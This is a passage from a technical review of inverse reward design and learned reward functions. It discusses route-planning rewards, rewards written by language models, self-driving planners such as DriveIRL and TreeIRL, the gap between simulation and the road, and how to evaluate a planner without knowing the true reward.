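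The baseline was a hand-designed reward, the kind that inverse reward design starts from. It combined predicted travel time with manually tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the route with the highest reward exactly matched the driver's actual route in 42.8% of trips with the hand-tuned reward and 49.6% with the learned one. Choosing the fastest route matched 38.9%. The average overlap between predicted and actual driving routes rose less, from 69.1% with the hand-tuned reward to 72.1% with the learned one, so many of the new exact matches probably replaced routes that were already nearly right. For mopeds and scooters, tested in nine metropolitan areas, the exact match rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

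In route planning, a practical reason to learn a reward instead of copying behaviour is that the reward for each turn stays the same when the destination changes. The system can store those rewards once and use a fast search to plan a route to any destination. A copied policy would have to learn what to do at each of 200 million road segments for every possible destination.

However, much of what the system learned would not help on a new road. In the nine test areas, the hand-tuned reward matched 42.7% of driving routes. A neural network that scored general properties, such as road type and surface, matched 46.3%. Adding a separate learned reward for every road segment raised this to 50.3%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from these segment rewards, which don't help with roads outside the data. A reward function trained in one region also did worse in others, which the researchers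 attribute to local preferences.

Some of these segment rewards make up for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the system learned a large bonus for it. The bonus produces the right route with the faulty map, but if someone corrected the map, it would make the road too attractive until the next round of training. This resembles the lever station, where a reward for pulling lever a worked only with the old wiring.

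All the drivers also had navigation switched on, so many of them presumably took a route the app had suggested. Their trips may partly reflect how an earlier version of the software chose routes. The choice model also assumes that drivers weigh up many possible routes, though most drivers probably looked at only a few on a screen. The researchers acknowledge that imperfect demonstrations will teach the system some rewards that people don't really have.

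The model of how drivers choose routes mattered much less than the segment rewards. The best version assumes that a driver considers many paths for the first ten steps and then follows the best route. It matched 50.3% of routes, against 50.1% for the maximum-entropy rule and 49.9% for another standard model. With this much data, and with test roads that were also in the training set, small errors in the driver model did little harm.

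### Rewards written by language models

Designers can also have a language model write the reward, as Eureka does. DrEureka, a follow-up aimed at moving policies from simulators to physical robots, also designs the conditions the policy trains under. Training under varied conditions may help a policy cope with dynamics that the simulator gets slightly wrong, but it doesn't identify which parts of the reward are unreliable.

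In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes reward code from expert demonstrations. The system keeps the programs that best separate the expert's states from those reached by random policies, and later from those reached by policies trained on its own earlier rewards. On a simulated four-legged ant, policies trained on these rewards scored 5,707 or 6,085, depending on the language model. Training on the true reward gave 6,239, and GAIL, which learns to imitate the expert, reached 5,521 with 200 demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL scored 6,521 and GRACE scored 5,921.

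An advantage of writing a reward function as code is that an engineer can read it. If she thinks to look for lava, she can see when the program leaves it out, whereas a neural network gives lava an arbitrary score without any warning.

A reward program can also look better or worse depending on when in training the system tests it. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet. At several points in training, they copied the partly trained policy, briefly trained each copy further under a different reward, and compared the results. Early on, the ranking was unstable or favoured a reward that gave frequent credit for progress. Later, a reward closer to the actual task consistently ranked first.

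Wu and colleagues therefore tried training briefly on the first reward, then switching to the second. Over eight runs, this raised the average final success score to 0.16, from 0.02 with the second reward throughout. The best time to switch differed between sets of rewards written by language models. To interpret such a reward in context, a robot would also need to know how far the policy had trained when the system chose that reward.

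*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six such systems, all in simulation. Five had access to the benchmark's own score while searching for a reward function. The sixth, *RDA*, uses a vision-language model to judge from images whether the policy has completed the task. RDA was less consistent than the others on tasks with humanoids and with robots that assist patients.

People also struggled to judge the assistive and humanoid tasks. Two of the paper's authors watched videos of the policies and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score on tabletop manipulation, but only 0.36 on the assistive tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks, where success depends on quantities that are hard to see, such as how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm. In some clips, the camera angle hid the relevant outcome. The vision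 model scored those clips anyway, and the researchers discovered the problem only when they watched the footage themselves.

Errors in a learned reward matter more on a physical robot in a kitchen, because there is no benchmark score to check the reward against. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, a policy trained against a video-scoring model opened the wrong drawer on a physical arm nearly three times as often as the untrained policy did. Earlier work with photographs of finished tasks found that asking people to check the highest-scoring images helps, but people have to keep doing it.

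### Whether any of these systems model the intended context

These reward-writing systems look for a reward that works well in a given environment. *RDA* takes one instruction, one environment and one learning algorithm, and defines the best reward as the one that scores highest. Singh, Lewis and Barto's original version averaged over a distribution of environments. Neither version produces the range of rewards that would have done equally well, which a robot needs to recognise that it is in an unfamiliar environment.

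*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that designers usually imagine a distribution of behaviour and write a reward that captures what they want under that distribution. It formalises this as a correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward in the situations that some *base policy* visits, the kind of condition that Liu and colleagues' max-min method uses.

The context here is a pattern of behaviour instead of a list of environments. This could suit a self-driving car, because its developer already has many hours of recorded human driving that could serve as the base policy. The learned score would then be most trustworthy in ordinary traffic and least trustworthy just before a crash, because human drivers rarely get into that situation. Tomov and colleagues similarly note that systems that imitate human drivers can struggle with dangerous situations because these rarely appear in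 the data.

### What the robot can perceive

A learned reward can only account for what the robot measures. DriveIRL's network receives six kinds of measurement for each trajectory, including time to collision and distance to the vehicle ahead. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed time to collision, the simulated collision rate rose from 0.1% to 5.5%. The car also depends on other software to detect road users and supply a map. If that software misses a fallen ladder, every candidate reward scores driving over it the same as driving on clear road, so even a worst-case planner has no reason to steer around it.

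In the kind of self-driving software described here, the planner receives labelled boxes instead of camera images. This setup resembles the Lavaland condition with classifier features, where the cautious robot struggled most.

The robot's candidate rewards may also leave out something a person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* studies robots that learn from people's physical corrections during a task. Suppose someone pushes a robot's arm because the cup it holds is tilting, but the candidate rewards involve only speed and height above the table. If the push happens to lower the arm, the robot infers that the person wants the cup closer to the table. Keeping a posterior over the candidates doesn't prevent this error, because none of them includes the cup's tilt.

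The proposed remedy is for the robot to estimate how relevant a correction is to its candidate rewards. If the correction would be a poor way to achieve any of those rewards, the robot learns little from it. A similar check could help inverse reward design when a designer's rewards for different environments seem to contradict each other, as with the artificial turf and the new lawn.

### When the simulator and the road disagree

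The simulators in the driving studies replay other vehicles' recorded movements, so those vehicles don't react to the car being tested. If the test car drives more slowly than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may run into it. Phan-Minh and colleagues' simulator also moved the car exactly along its planned path, without modelling the steering or the engine. Tomov and colleagues added a far more realistic simulation of the whole car, in which the four planners had between 0.03 and 0.05 front collisions per run, but their takeover rates on the road differed by a factor of 12.

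The comfort results reversed between simulation and the road. DriveIRL braked abruptly less often than TreeIRL in the realistic simulation (0.18 times per run against 0.22) but more often on the road (once every 0.43 miles against once every 1.11 miles). Tomov and colleagues think the main reason is that safety drivers brake suddenly when they take over, which they had to do far more often with DriveIRL.

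Another failure came from a delay in the car's software. A separate program converts the planned trajectory into one the car can follow, and the researchers tried a slow, thorough version and a fast, simple one. For the search planner with the hand-written reward, the two were nearly equal in simulation, with 0.29 and 0.27 abrupt brakings per run. On the road, the car braked abruptly once every 0.60 miles with the slow version and once every 1.49 miles with the fast one.

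Tomov and colleagues suspect that the search planner was replanning faster than the slow program could process its requests. After requesting gentle braking, the planner would plan again several times before the program had finished, each time treating the last request as already carried out. The requested braking built up to the maximum, and the slow program then passed on a sudden hard stop. The reward penalised harsh braking in both cases, but the planner's model of how the car would respond was wrong.

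Road test results are noisy too. DriveIRL with the slow program braked abruptly once every 1.57 miles in one set of drives and once every 0.43 miles in another, so differences in traffic or routes may explain some of the smaller gaps between planners.

### Planning in a tenth of a second

Planning is the slow part of inverse reward design, and a car has to keep planning as it drives. Tomov and colleagues wanted a new plan at least every 100 milliseconds. A search that used a learned policy to simulate the future took 912 milliseconds, so they replaced the policy with a simple car-following formula, which cut the time to 10 milliseconds. The Google researchers had an easier planning problem, because turns on a road map have predictable results, but training the worldwide reward still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, spread over many machines.

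Inverse reward design could take less computation with a planner like DriveIRL's, which picks from a list of about 100 trajectories. Predicting what the car would do under a different proxy then only requires scoring that list. With 1,000 sampled proxies and 1,000 training scenes, there are 100 million scores, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds if each is a weighted sum of a few features. The car could then apply the worst-case rule to its list while driving. This covers only one decision at a time, so it would miss differences between rewards that appear only over a whole journey.

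### Judging a robot without the true reward

Nobody knows the true reward for driving on a public road, so researchers can't compute regret. They instead use quantities they can measure, which can give conflicting results.

One measure of a planner is how closely it matches a human driver, which is also what the learned scores aim for. Of the seven planners that Tomov and colleagues tested in their simpler simulator, DriveIRL stayed closest to the human's path, at an average distance of 3.53 metres, compared with 3.75 metres for TreeIRL. Yet DriveIRL needed 12 times as many takeovers per mile as TreeIRL.

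Collisions would be a more direct measure than takeovers, but a safety driver steps in before they happen, so the count on the road is always zero. Takeovers depend partly on how nervous the driver is. When Tomov and colleagues simulated what would have happened without the interventions, they found that a substantial number had been unnecessary. They defend counting takeovers because it reflects how safe the car feels to a passenger. But a car can feel safe and still have a rare, serious fault that a few hundred miles of driving would probably not reveal.

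The other substitutes have similar gaps. Counting violations, as He and Dragan did, overlooks near misses that break no rule. Requiring an exact match with a driver's route counts equally good alternatives as wrong. Human ratings can vary between raters. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* agreed much less about whether a robot moved naturally (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether it had completed the task (0.83).

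*Correlated Proxies* suggests the easier standard of checking whether the new policy does better than the base policy, instead of how far it falls short of the best one. Evaluators then don't need to know the best possible behaviour, but they still need some measure of true reward.

Researchers could measure regret directly on a small physical robot by using the method from the user studies. They could choose a true reward they can measure, such as delivery time plus a penalty for every metre driven on grass, and show participants the behaviour it produces in one yard. Participants would write their own rewards to reproduce that behaviour, and the robot would then use those rewards in a second yard with a new kind of surface. If there were only a few possible routes, the researchers could drive them all to find the best one. The experiment would include real sensors, wheel slip and delays,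 but not the difficulty of deciding what one wants.
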